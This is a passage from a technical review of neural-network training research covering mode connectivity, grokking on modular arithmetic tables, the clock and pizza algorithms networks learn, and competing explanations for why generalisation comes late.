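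They also trained GPT-2 language models. Straight lines between unaligned models had substantial barriers, even when the same optimiser had trained both. Low-loss curves connected models for every combination of optimisers. Along a curve from an AdamW model to a Muon model, the weight matrices changed gradually from one optimiser's characteristic pattern to the other's.

These results don't contradict the conjecture, because the theorems concern curved paths and the straight lines joined networks whose neurons had not been aligned. But they limit how far one can extend it, because "most solutions" has no meaning until one specifies the optimiser, and in a narrow network two optimisers can reach perfect fits with a barrier on every path between them.

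(Strictly, the proof covers the two solutions as training leaves them. Reordering the neurons of one might still move it into the other's piece.)

### Do connected networks compute alike?

Two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways, for example if one recognises objects by their shape and the other by their background. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call two networks mechanistically similar if they ignore the same changes to the input. If moving an object to a new background raises the loss of one network but not the other, the two use different mechanisms.

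They made such pairs on purpose. In one version of CIFAR-10, they added a small box to each image, and the box's position revealed the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these images relied on the box, as one would expect from a network's bias toward simple cues. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they moved the box at random. A second ResNet-18, trained without boxes, wasn't affected by them.

It was easy to find a curved path with low loss between the two networks, but loss did not stay low along a straight path, even after permutation alignment. No path maintained performance on all the altered images, so the network changes from one mechanism to the other somewhere along the curve while its ordinary loss stays low. A low-loss curved path between two networks is therefore almost no evidence that they share a mechanism.

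Lubana and colleagues conclude that two networks with no straight low-loss path between them, even after accounting for symmetries, must use different mechanisms. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained network on new data, often leaves the network linearly connected to its starting point. A network that relied on a misleading cue may therefore still rely on it after fine-tuning on clean data. Lubana and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier between the old network and the new one, and report that it removes reliance on such cues better than several alternatives on synthetic data.

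Straight paths of low loss don't always connect fine-tuned networks. Ainsworth and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned language models to classify text. The resulting models fell into separate clusters, with low loss on straight lines within a cluster and barriers between clusters. The clusters also generalised differently to unusual test sentences. Models in one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while models in another relied on sentence structure, a difference that barely showed in ordinary test performance.

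In these two cases a barrier did mark a difference in mechanism, but it isn't a reliable sign of one in general. Two ordinary ResNet18s trained on the same images keep a barrier of 16% after alignment, and rescaling their neurons removes nine tenths of it. Correcting the size of the signals shouldn't remove a difference in mechanism, so one has to rule out variance collapse and a poor permutation before taking a barrier as evidence of different mechanisms. Nor does the lack of a barrier show that two networks share a mechanism, since very wide networks can connect by running two computations side by side.

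### Barriers and test error

Barrier height is a poor predictor of how well the networks at its ends generalise. Entezari and colleagues found that shallow networks with lower barriers tended to have lower test error, but deeper networks did not fit this pattern. Without alignment, a network with one hidden layer had a test error of 43.6% on CIFAR-10 and a barrier of 48.6 points. ResNet18 had a much lower test error, 16.9%, but a higher barrier, 89.7 points.

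We can't infer the test loss from a flat training loss along the line either, as the linear model with one training example showed. If the test loss is also flat, the averaged networks generalise to new data from the same source. To find out whether they generalise to a different source, we have to measure the loss along the line on data where the possible cues disagree, such as images with the box in the wrong place.

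## Grokking: generalisation long after memorisation

In grokking, a single ordinary training run reaches a perfect fit that only memorises and then, much later, one that generalises. In the experiments described so far, the two kinds of fit came from separate runs, and Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas had to prepare a special starting point to get a perfect fit that generalised badly.

### Filling in a table

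In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave small networks a task that they compare to solving a sudoku. The network trains on some entries of a table and has to fill in the rest. The table lists all the results of a binary operation, which takes two symbols and returns a third, with one row for each first symbol and one column for each second symbol.

One of the tables was division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. The table has $97\times96=9312$ entries, because the divisor can't be zero. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so in its input 5 was no closer to 6 than to 80. It was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that represent the symbols.

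Trained on half of the table, the network fitted that half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it had made hardly any progress on the other half, and its accuracy there became nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. The rise took up most of the run, though it looks like a sudden jump on a logarithmic time axis.

Generalisation takes longer when the network trains on a smaller share of the table. Power and colleagues tested this on a table of permutations of five objects, where the operation is to apply one permutation after another. Between 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point less raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% multiplied the time by between five and eight. Over the same range, the time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. The network still reached 100% test accuracy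 with less data, although less data usually makes the final result worse. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

Some operations never generalised within the allotted steps. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network only memorised, even with 95% of the table.

Weight decay helped more than any other change to training that Power and colleagues tried. It more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives. But they left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin, so it can't be part of the definition of grokking, however often experiments use it.

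### Defining the delay

The grokking delay is the number of steps between two crossings of an accuracy threshold:

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}$$

where $T_{\text{train}}$ is the first step at which training accuracy reaches the threshold, and $T_{\text{test}}$ is the first step at which test accuracy does. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, set both thresholds at 99%. In their standard run, a small network learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the table. It fitted the training data by step 1,000 and reached 99% test accuracy at step 33,000, which gives a delay of 32,000 steps.

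Test accuracy stood at 19.9% during the wait. Manir and Rupa call this near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%. The accuracy is probably higher because their network adds the vectors for its two inputs, so it gives the same output for $a+b$ and $b+a$. When it memorises one entry, it also gets the mirror-image entry right, and about 20% of the test entries have their mirror image in the training set. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a network that, after memorising, was right on the mirror images of its training pairs and failed on every other test pair. Test accuracy before generalisation should therefore be compared with what memorising alone would give, which can be well above guessing.

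A run counts as grokking if the network fits its training data early, at that point does no better on test data than memorising allows, and later does well on test data without any change to the training. Researchers haven't agreed on how long the delay must be. In the first experiment, $T_{\text{test}}$ was about a thousand times $T_{\text{train}}$. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, count any delay above zero, as long as it occurs in all ten repeated runs.

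*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that moving the accuracy threshold from 95% to 99% can also change the reported delay. Song and Ye use 99% for training accuracy and 98% for test accuracy, because some of their runs stayed just above 98% for a long time, which they didn't want to count as grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds that learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events. A model can have the right feature at nearly the right strength and still miss the threshold, because remnants of fitting the training set disturb its answers.

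The definition isn't specific to neural networks, and *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports such delays in linear regression and Gaussian processes. The delay in transformers may have a different cause, even if the curves look similar. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) fits the definition more loosely. It measures delays in learning grammar, using a threshold of 80% accuracy on questions where guessing gives 50%.

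### Double descent, slow learning and thresholds

In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again, usually as the network gets larger but sometimes as training continues. In grokking, by contrast, test accuracy is never good before its late rise. Both can occur in the same run. In the division experiment, test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell, which is a double descent of the loss, while test accuracy stayed low and then climbed.

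Grokking requires a delay between fitting the training data and doing well on test data. If a network takes 100,000 steps to fit its training data and starts doing well on test data at the same moment, the task is hard, but the network hasn't grokked.

A metric with a threshold can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a network predicts 25 numbers and gets credit only if all of them are right. If its errors are independent, raising its accuracy on each number from 90% to 99% raises its chance of getting credit from 7% to 78%. Accuracy on a single answer has a milder version of this problem, because the network gets no credit until it scores the right answer above all the others.

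The threshold affects how sharp the rise looks, but it can't produce the delay. The training and test curves use the same metric, and the training curve crosses the threshold long before the test curve. The test loss, which has no threshold, also falls late.

### Depth, architecture and activation

Manir and Rupa studied which features of a network matter for grokking. In their depth experiment, networks with two layers grokked in four of five runs, those with four layers in none, and those with eight layers in three of five. But the eight-layer networks were also twice as wide and had residual connections and layer normalisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth.

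Their activation experiment undermines the four-layer result as well. They trained four-layer networks with three activations in two settings and gave each run 400,000 steps (GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU):

| Activation | Narrow network, stronger weight decay: runs that grokked | Mean delay | Wide network, weaker weight decay: runs that grokked | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 45,600 |
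| ReLU | 2 of 5 | 266,000 | 5 of 5 | 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5 | 242,667 | 2 of 5 | 188,000 |

The failed four-layer networks from the depth experiment had the settings in the top left. In the other setting, four-layer GELU networks grokked every time. Manir and Rupa first suggest that the failed networks were stuck in a memorised solution, but later say that weight decay kept them from memorising the training set in the first place. The second explanation fits their data better, since they list no step at which these networks fitted the training data. (The learning rate also differed between the two settings, so weight decay may not be the whole story.)

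The difference in delay between transformers and ordinary layered networks also mostly disappeared with better settings for each. In an earlier comparison, the transformer's delay was 2.18 times as long. The ratio was now 1.11, with mean delays of 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the layered network, and the transformer's delays varied much more from run to run. Reported effects of architecture on grokking are therefore hard to trust unless the experimenters tuned the optimiser and weight decay separately for each network.

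### Weight decay within a window

Manir and Rupa conclude that weight decay matters most and works only within a narrow range. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, give a clear example of such a range. They trained a two-layer network on 80% of an addition table, after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones:

- Without weight decay, the network memorised everything, including the wrong labels, and got none of the test entries right.
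- With a strength of 0.0001, it got nearly everything right on the test set and still remembered the wrong labels.
- With 0.0005, it generalised and gave up the wrong labels.
- With 0.001, training failed to converge.

In the second case, a single network generalised from the rule and memorised the exceptions, much as Nakkiran and colleagues' linear classifier did.

The original run grokked without weight decay, which seems at odds with this result. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) also found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. But they computed each gradient on the whole training set and stopped after 40,000 passes. Power and colleagues trained for a million steps on random batches, and found that the noise from this sampling helps generalisation. So the results may not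 conflict, though nobody has shown that the noise explains the difference. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves, for a simpler model, that the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

### Large enough to memorise quickly

Small networks can generalise without delay. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for various primes $p$. The smallest networks learned neither the training half nor the held-out half. Somewhat larger networks learned both halves together, and only networks above a still larger size consistently memorised the training half first.

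Song and Ye found that transformers well above the size needed to memorise the training set still generalised without delay. They estimated that size by measuring how much random data their transformers could store, which was about 0.785 bits per weight. For $p=113$, the training half has 6,328 entries, and memorising them takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 weights.

What matters more is how quickly a network memorises. Song and Ye trained the same networks on random labels and found that the number of passes through the data needed to fit them was roughly

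$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1f}$$

where $f$ is the share of the network's capacity that the data take up. A network that needs half of its capacity takes about 3,100 passes, and one that needs only a tenth takes about 37. As networks get larger, the time to memorise falls much faster than the time to generalise. Consistent delays begin near the size at which the two times are equal, though with a systematic offset.

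Their formulas also imply that no network should grok consistently for primes above about 168. At $p=197$ and $p=199$, every size they tested had at least one run without a delay. This is a good sign for the theory, since they had fitted the formulas only to primes up to 139. It also agrees with Power and colleagues' finding that more data closes the gap between memorisation and generalisation, because half of a larger table contains more entries.

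### When more data slow learning down

More data shortens the delay but doesn't always make learning faster. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers to compare two five-letter strings by writing out a six-by-six table of alignment scores. The networks reached high test accuracy in the fewest steps with an intermediate number of examples. With more examples, training and test accuracy rose close together, but both rose later. On three-digit multiplication, more examples sped up learning at first, but further examples hardly changed the time it took.

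Part of the reason may be that small samples contain chance correlations that help training. One example is Rule 90, studied by So and colleagues, in which a cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. This is the parity of two bits, so over all possible inputs neither neighbour predicts the result by itself. But in a small random sample, one of them usually predicts it slightly better than chance, which gives gradient descent something to start from. The correlation weakens as the sample grows. When So and colleagues biased the training data to strengthen such correlations, networks generalised sooner on unbiased test data. When they balanced the data to remove some of the correlations, networks took longer to fit the training data.

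They also attached four random bits to each alignment table. A network can learn these bits only by memorising them, so its accuracy on them shows how much it has memorised. As test accuracy began to rise, accuracy on the training tables was roughly the sum of test accuracy and accuracy on the random bits. On this task, the network began to generalise before it had finished memorising.

### Addition by rotation

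Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. It soon fitted the training entries perfectly, but its test accuracy came close to 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers then used the weights to work out in detail the algorithm it had learned.

The network places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. For some whole number $k$, called a frequency, it does the following:

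1. It represents the input $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $2\pi ka/p$, and does the same for $b$.
2. It multiplies these values and combines the products to get the cosine and sine of the sum of the two angles. For the cosine, the rule is $\cos(u+v)=\cos u\cos v-\sin u\sin v$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

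With $p=5$, $k=1$, $a=2$ and $b=4$, each unit corresponds to 72°, so the inputs become 144° and 288°. Their sum is 432°, which is the same direction as 72°, the angle for 1. Answer 1 is 0° away and scores 1. Answers 0 and 2 are 72° away and score 0.31, and answers 3 and 4 are 144° away and score −0.81. The network outputs 1, which is correct because $2+4=6$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Angles repeat every 360°, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 5.

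With $p=113$, one frequency separates the answers poorly. The right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/113)=0.998$. The network therefore adds the scores for several frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because an answer that is close on one circle is far away on another.

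### Evidence from removing frequencies

Periodic patterns in the weights don't prove that the network uses them, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account by ablation, which means removing part of the computation and measuring how the loss changes.

They wrote the network's scores as a sum of waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss a lot, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. They also looked at the 512 neurons whose signals determine the scores. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, only ten directions in these signals should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

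A sum of five cosines, each with a fitted coefficient, explained 95% of the variation in the scores. Few networks have been explained this completely, but the explanation took a lot of manual work, even for a network with one layer and one task.

### Progress hidden behind a flat curve

Knowing the final algorithm makes it possible to look for it earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues used two progress measures, which are continuous quantities that track the growth of a learned mechanism before it is visible in test accuracy. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the mechanism grows. The excluded loss is the training loss after removing those five frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network starts to depend on the mechanism.

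| Phase | Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit here is the part of a network that carries out one mechanism. During the second phase, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed, even though the network was replacing its memorised answers with the rotation algorithm. The test loss dropped only in the third phase, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The network had learned the algorithm well before its test accuracy improved.

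This is strong evidence that grokking, at least in this case, isn't a lucky jump from one solution to another. But the phases may differ in other networks. In the transformer, the sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation, then fell more sharply as the test loss dropped. When He and colleagues trained a two-layer network on three quarters of the addition table modulo 23, the weights were still growing while the test loss fell sharply. Weight decay took over only later.

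The restricted and excluded losses also can't predict grokking in a new run, because computing them requires knowing which frequencies the trained network will use. Nanda and colleagues say they can't tell in advance when the transition will come. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) describes an early-warning measure without this built-in limitation, but its test set contained only five runs that grokked. The median alarm came 574 steps early, and the 95% interval ran from 226 steps late to 2,426 steps early.

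### The pizza algorithm

Networks don't always add by rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found the "clock" and describe another, the "pizza". The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it couldn't depend on the inputs, and trained the network to add modulo 59. The network still put the numbers on circles, but then it averaged the points for the two inputs.

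With $p=5$, the inputs 2 and 4 sit at 144° and 288°, and the point halfway between them lies inside the circle in the direction of 216°. The inputs 3 and 3 both sit at 216°, so their midpoint does too. The midpoint of 0 and 1 lies at 36°, exactly opposite. All three pairs add up to 1, and their midpoints all fall on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The score for answer $c$ becomes

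$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks as the midpoint approaches the centre, where the lines meet and the answers are hard to tell apart. For 3 and 3 it is 1, but for 2 and 4 it is only 0.31.

This lets us test which of the two algorithms a network uses. In a pizza network, the score of the right answer should depend on the difference between the inputs, and it did in the network with fixed attention. When one circle was isolated, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula explained 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved like a clock. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect pizza algorithms in parallel, each making up for inputs that the others handled badly, and some networks that didn't use circles at all. So the same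 training data can lead to different algorithms, depending on the architecture and sometimes on the random initial weights.

### One algorithm or several

A similar dispute arose over tables of permutations. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount that one group of researchers extended the rotation algorithm to permutations, representing each permutation by a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Stander and colleagues then took apart networks trained under the same conditions and found that these used cosets instead. A coset is a block of elements that are equivalent in some respect. Modulo 6, for example, $\{0,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,5\}$ are cosets, because the numbers in each leave the same remainder after division by 3. (Power and colleagues had already seen permutations cluster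 by coset in one of their trained networks.)

McCracken and colleagues argue that all the known solutions to modular addition follow one plan, which they model on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number below 91 belongs to both cosets.

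A prime such as 113 has no useful cosets of this kind, because its only factors are 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets instead. At frequency 14, for instance, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, because $14\times8=112$ is one step short of the 113 that make a full turn. A neuron tuned to this frequency might respond strongly to 40, a little less to 32 and 48, and less still to 24 and 56. Its response narrows the answer to that group, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it further.

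This also explains why so few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies chosen at random have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every wrong one by 0.4 points out of 4. In their experiments, the number of frequencies in clock, pizza and ordinary layered networks grew roughly logarithmically.

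Whether this makes clock and pizza the same algorithm depends on the level of detail. Both combine several coarse clues, but they compute the clues differently, and different inputs are hard for each. It is still a conjecture that this approach extends to permutations and other groups.

### Deriving the waves from training

None of this explains why gradient descent finds waves. Two studies from 2026 try to derive them from the training process.

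He and colleagues follow the frequencies inside each neuron of a two-layer network. A neuron's random starting weights contain a small amount of every frequency. Each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its size and on how well its phase (the position of its peaks) in the incoming weights matches its phase in the outgoing weights. A frequency that starts relatively large and well matched soon outgrows the rest, until the neuron contains almost only that frequency. Their theory replaces ReLU with squaring and assumes small starting weights. The replacement is fairly mild, since a network trained with ReLU still got every answer right after they swapped in squaring.

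Their derivation uses waves from the start, and Wang and colleagues object that this assumes part of what needs explaining. They begin with the training data instead. For a fixed $a$, addition modulo $p$ shifts every $b$ by $a$ places, and when the weights are small, these shifts drive learning. The shifts commute, so by a standard result they all have the same eigenvectors, which are the waves. The equations therefore split into a separate set for each frequency, just as those for a deep linear network split into modes.

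Suppose that one frequency has the same size $s$ in the neuron's weights for $a$, for $b$ and for the answer, and that its phases match. The equations of Wang and colleagues then reduce to

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = Cs^2-\lambda s$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The frequency grows only if it starts above $\lambda/C$, and otherwise shrinks to nothing. In their experiment, most neurons did shrink towards zero, while the few that grew were each dominated by one frequency.

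These derivations explain why waves appear on this task and which ones a neuron keeps. But they hold only while the weights are small, and a network that groks has already fitted its training data with much larger weights, so they can't predict how long it will keep relying on what it has memorised.

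## Why generalisation comes late

When a network groks, its weights keep changing slowly after it has fitted the training data. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for this. They are easier to judge after working through a case in which the delay in generalisation can be calculated.

### A delay that one can calculate

Take linear regression with more weights than training examples. The model adds up $m$ fixed features of the input, each multiplied by a weight, and the right answers come from a model of the same kind with weights $\theta^*$. The $n$ training examples vary along at most $n$ directions in weight space. If $s$ is the average squared size of the training inputs along one of these directions, gradient descent with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ changes the weight in that direction at the rate

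$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -s(\theta-\theta^*)-\lambda\theta$$

The weight therefore approaches $s\theta^*/(s+\lambda)$, and its distance from that value shrinks like $e^{-(s+\lambda)t}$. Along a direction that the training inputs don't cover, $s=0$ and the weight decays like $e^{-\lambda t}$.

Suppose the right answer is always zero, so the squared error in each direction is proportional to $\theta^2$. With $s=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the squared error falls by a factor of 10,000 by $t\approx4.6$ in a direction that the data cover, and by $t\approx460$ in a direction that they don't cover. The training error depends only on the covered directions, while the test error depends on all of them. The model therefore takes about a hundred times longer to generalise than to fit its training data.

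Weight decay shrinks the random starting weights in the uncovered directions to zero whatever the target is, because the data contain no information about the target there. So the test error can vanish only if the target has no component in those directions, or if new inputs hardly vary along them. A small error also remains in the covered directions, since the weight settles at 99% of its target value in this example.

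Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\nu^2$ the variance of the starting weights, and $\sigma$ the smallest variance of the features in any direction. If there are enough examples, enough surplus weights and little enough weight decay, then with high probability the test error stays above a chosen level $c$ until at least step

$$t_2 = \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{2\left(\sqrt{c/\sigma}+\|\theta^*\|\right)^2}$$

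Their bound on the time to fit the training data doesn't contain $\lambda$, but halving the weight decay doubles $t_2$, so a small enough weight decay makes the delay as long as one likes. The test error still becomes small eventually, because the theorem requires a sample large enough, relative to the size of the target, that the uncovered part has little effect on the error.

In the standard experiment, with 100 examples, 1,000 weights, $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, a version of the bounds for Gaussian data implies that the model fits the training data by about step 1,500 and doesn't generalise before about step 12,000. The measured times followed the predicted trends across different settings.

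However, the target in this experiment is so small that a model that always outputs zero would have a test error of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold for success. To generalise, the model only has to lose the effect of its random initial weights. The same is true of the experiments in which both layers of a ReLU network were trained to output zero. A network that groks modular addition also has to learn how to do the addition, and the linear model doesn't show how long that takes.

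### Waiting for the weights to shrink

*Omnigrok*, by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), applies a similar idea to neural networks. Training loss plotted against the norm of the weights is shaped like an L, and test loss is shaped like a U. Large weights of almost any size fit the training data, but only weights in a middle range generalise. A network that starts with very large weights fits its data quickly, but generalises only after weight decay has shrunk the weights into that range. The delay should therefore be longer when the starting weights are larger or the decay is weaker.

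Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn the idea into a formula. If the squared norm $V$ shrinks by a fraction $\gamma$ at each step, the delay should be roughly

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{V_{\text{memorised}}}{V_{\text{generalising}}}$$

They trained one-layer transformers on modular addition. In ten runs with the same settings, the formula predicted an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the actual average was 1,000. Across seven moduli, predicted and actual delays correlated at 0.91.

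They found $\gamma\approx0.0014$ and took this as a sign that AdamW speeds up the shrinking, since $\eta\lambda$ was only 0.001. But if each weight shrinks by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, the squared norm shrinks by about $2\eta\lambda$, or 0.002. The norm therefore fell more slowly than it would under weight decay alone, presumably because the gradients counteracted the decay.

The formula does worse when the learning rate changes. If the norms stay the same, the number of steps should be inversely proportional to the learning rate:

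| Learning rate | Average steps to generalise | Steps expected from the top row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 840 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1,680 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 3,360 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 8,400 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 16,800 |

Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm at memorisation may also depend on the learning rate. That dependence would have to be extremely strong, because the formula contains only the logarithm of the norm ratio. They also found that the delay was about 3.5 times as long for multiplication modulo 97 as for addition, and attributed this to a larger norm ratio. The norms they report give ratios of about 24 for multiplication and 14 for addition, a difference that lengthens the predicted delay by only a fifth. When they used the law at the moment of memorisation to predict the delay, the average error over 60 runs was 34.6%.

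A falling weight norm isn't a reliable sign of grokking, since the weights of He and colleagues' two-layer network were still growing while its test loss fell sharply. The norm account also doesn't explain why the solution with smaller weights is the one that generalises.

### Efficient circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a network switches from memorising to generalising because it can then produce the same scores with smaller weights. A network can contain one circuit that memorises and another that generalises, and it adds their scores for each answer. Cross-entropy loss rewards a higher score for the right answer, while weight decay penalises the squared norm of the weights that produce it. A circuit is efficient if it produces a high score with a small norm. Suppose the memorising circuit needs a squared norm of 200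 to reach a certain score and the generalising circuit needs 100. Replacing the memorising circuit with the generalising one halves the penalty without raising the cross-entropy loss, so gradient descent makes the replacement.

Generalisation is delayed only if the generalising circuit is also slower to learn than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which each circuit was a fixed table of answers multiplied by an adjustable strength. The strength was the product of two numbers, so it grew slowly if they started small. When the generalising circuit was slower to learn and more efficient, the test loss fell late. When both circuits learned equally fast, the delay disappeared, and when the generalising circuit was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

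Memorisation should become less efficient as the training set grows, because each extra example takes more weight to memorise, while a circuit that computes the rule already gets new examples right. In experiments, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weight norms to produce the same scores as the training set grew, but networks that used almost only the rotation algorithm for modular addition did not.

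There should therefore be a critical data size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. This led Varma and colleagues to predict two new effects:

- **Ungrokking.** They trained a network on the whole addition table modulo 113 until it generalised, then continued training on a small part of the table. Below a certain size, its test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. As predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where this happened.
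- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, a network might end with a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partly. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the table's 12,769 entries. At least six clearly ended this way, one of them with 83% test accuracy.

Ungrokking is better evidence than semi-grokking. Nothing in the reduced training set contradicts the rule the network has already learned, so the loss of the rule is hard to explain unless memorising has become more efficient. Semi-grokking appeared in only about six runs, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the six would also have generalised fully with longer training, in which case those runs were slow to generalise rather than evenly balanced between memorising and generalising.

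Varma and colleagues assume that the generalising circuit is learned slowly, and they list the cause as an open question. They also call their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, since networks can grok without weight decay.

### Building a representation

Generalisation may come late partly because a network has to arrange its inputs before any rule can work on them. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a small network that learns ordinary addition. The network gives each number $i$ a trainable vector $E_i$, adds the vectors of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. If $E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for both pairs, so a network that has learned $6+8$ also gets $5+9$ right.

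Training data create such equalities. If the decoder never gives two different inputs the same output, it can fit both $0+2$ and $1+1$ only if $E_0+E_2=2E_1$, and it can fit both $1+3$ and $2+2$ only if $E_1+E_3=2E_2$. Together these equations mean the four vectors are evenly spaced along a line. Therefore $E_0+E_3=E_1+E_2$, so a network also trained on $1+2$ can correctly answer $0+3$. If $2+2$ is missing from the training set, no such equation constrains $E_3$.

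This predicts a minimum amount of data. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that a training set is likely to fix the whole arrangement once it covers about 40% of the table. They also estimated how fast the vectors move into place by replacing the real loss with a simpler one that penalises broken equalities. In experiments, the number of steps needed rose sharply near 40% and fell with more data. The theory predicted this trend but not the exact times.

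In this account, grokking occurs when the decoder learns to memorise faster than the vectors become organised. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates and weight decay and found four outcomes: early generalisation, grokking, memorisation alone, and failure to fit the data. Grokking occurred at settings between those that gave early generalisation and those that gave memorisation alone, so they regard it as a result of poorly chosen settings.

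The simpler loss leaves out the decoder, though, so it can't predict how long a given decoder will keep relying on memorised answers. The arrangement of the vectors also doesn't fully explain ungrokking. The need for a minimum amount of data explains why a network can't learn the arrangement from too few examples, but not why it would lose one it has already learned.

### Features that change late

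Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, also attribute the delay to slow feature learning. If a network's initial features suit the task badly, its early lazy fit doesn't generalise. Test performance improves only once the features, which keep changing slowly, have changed enough. If this is right, making training richer from the start, or starting with better features, should shorten the delay.

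Lazy training probably fails on modular addition. The network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so at first it treats them all alike. Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) proved limits on how well kernel methods with this property can learn the task. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) proved that with large starting weights and weak weight decay, certain networks first approach a kernel solution and then move abruptly towards one with a small norm or a wide margin.

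Xu and colleagues object that this last result guarantees only a point that meets the standard conditions for an optimum, and such a point need not be the best solution or generalise well. They tried to prove a lazy-to-rich delay themselves and couldn't, even for a network that only had to learn to output zero. In lazy training each neuron stays near its starting point, but many small changes can add up to a large one, so Xu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network generalises early.

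The ridge-regression result shows that a delay doesn't require this transition. A linear model's features are fixed, so its training is lazy throughout, and it still generalises late.

### Unstable steps and rounding errors

Thilak and colleagues (2022) suggest that the optimiser plays a part. Adaptive methods such as Adam divide gradients by their recent size, so they can suddenly take large steps when the training loss is nearly zero and gradients are tiny. Training then goes through repeated cycles of loss spikes, which the researchers call slingshots. These cycles often accompany grokking in networks without weight decay, and could move a network away from a memorised solution.

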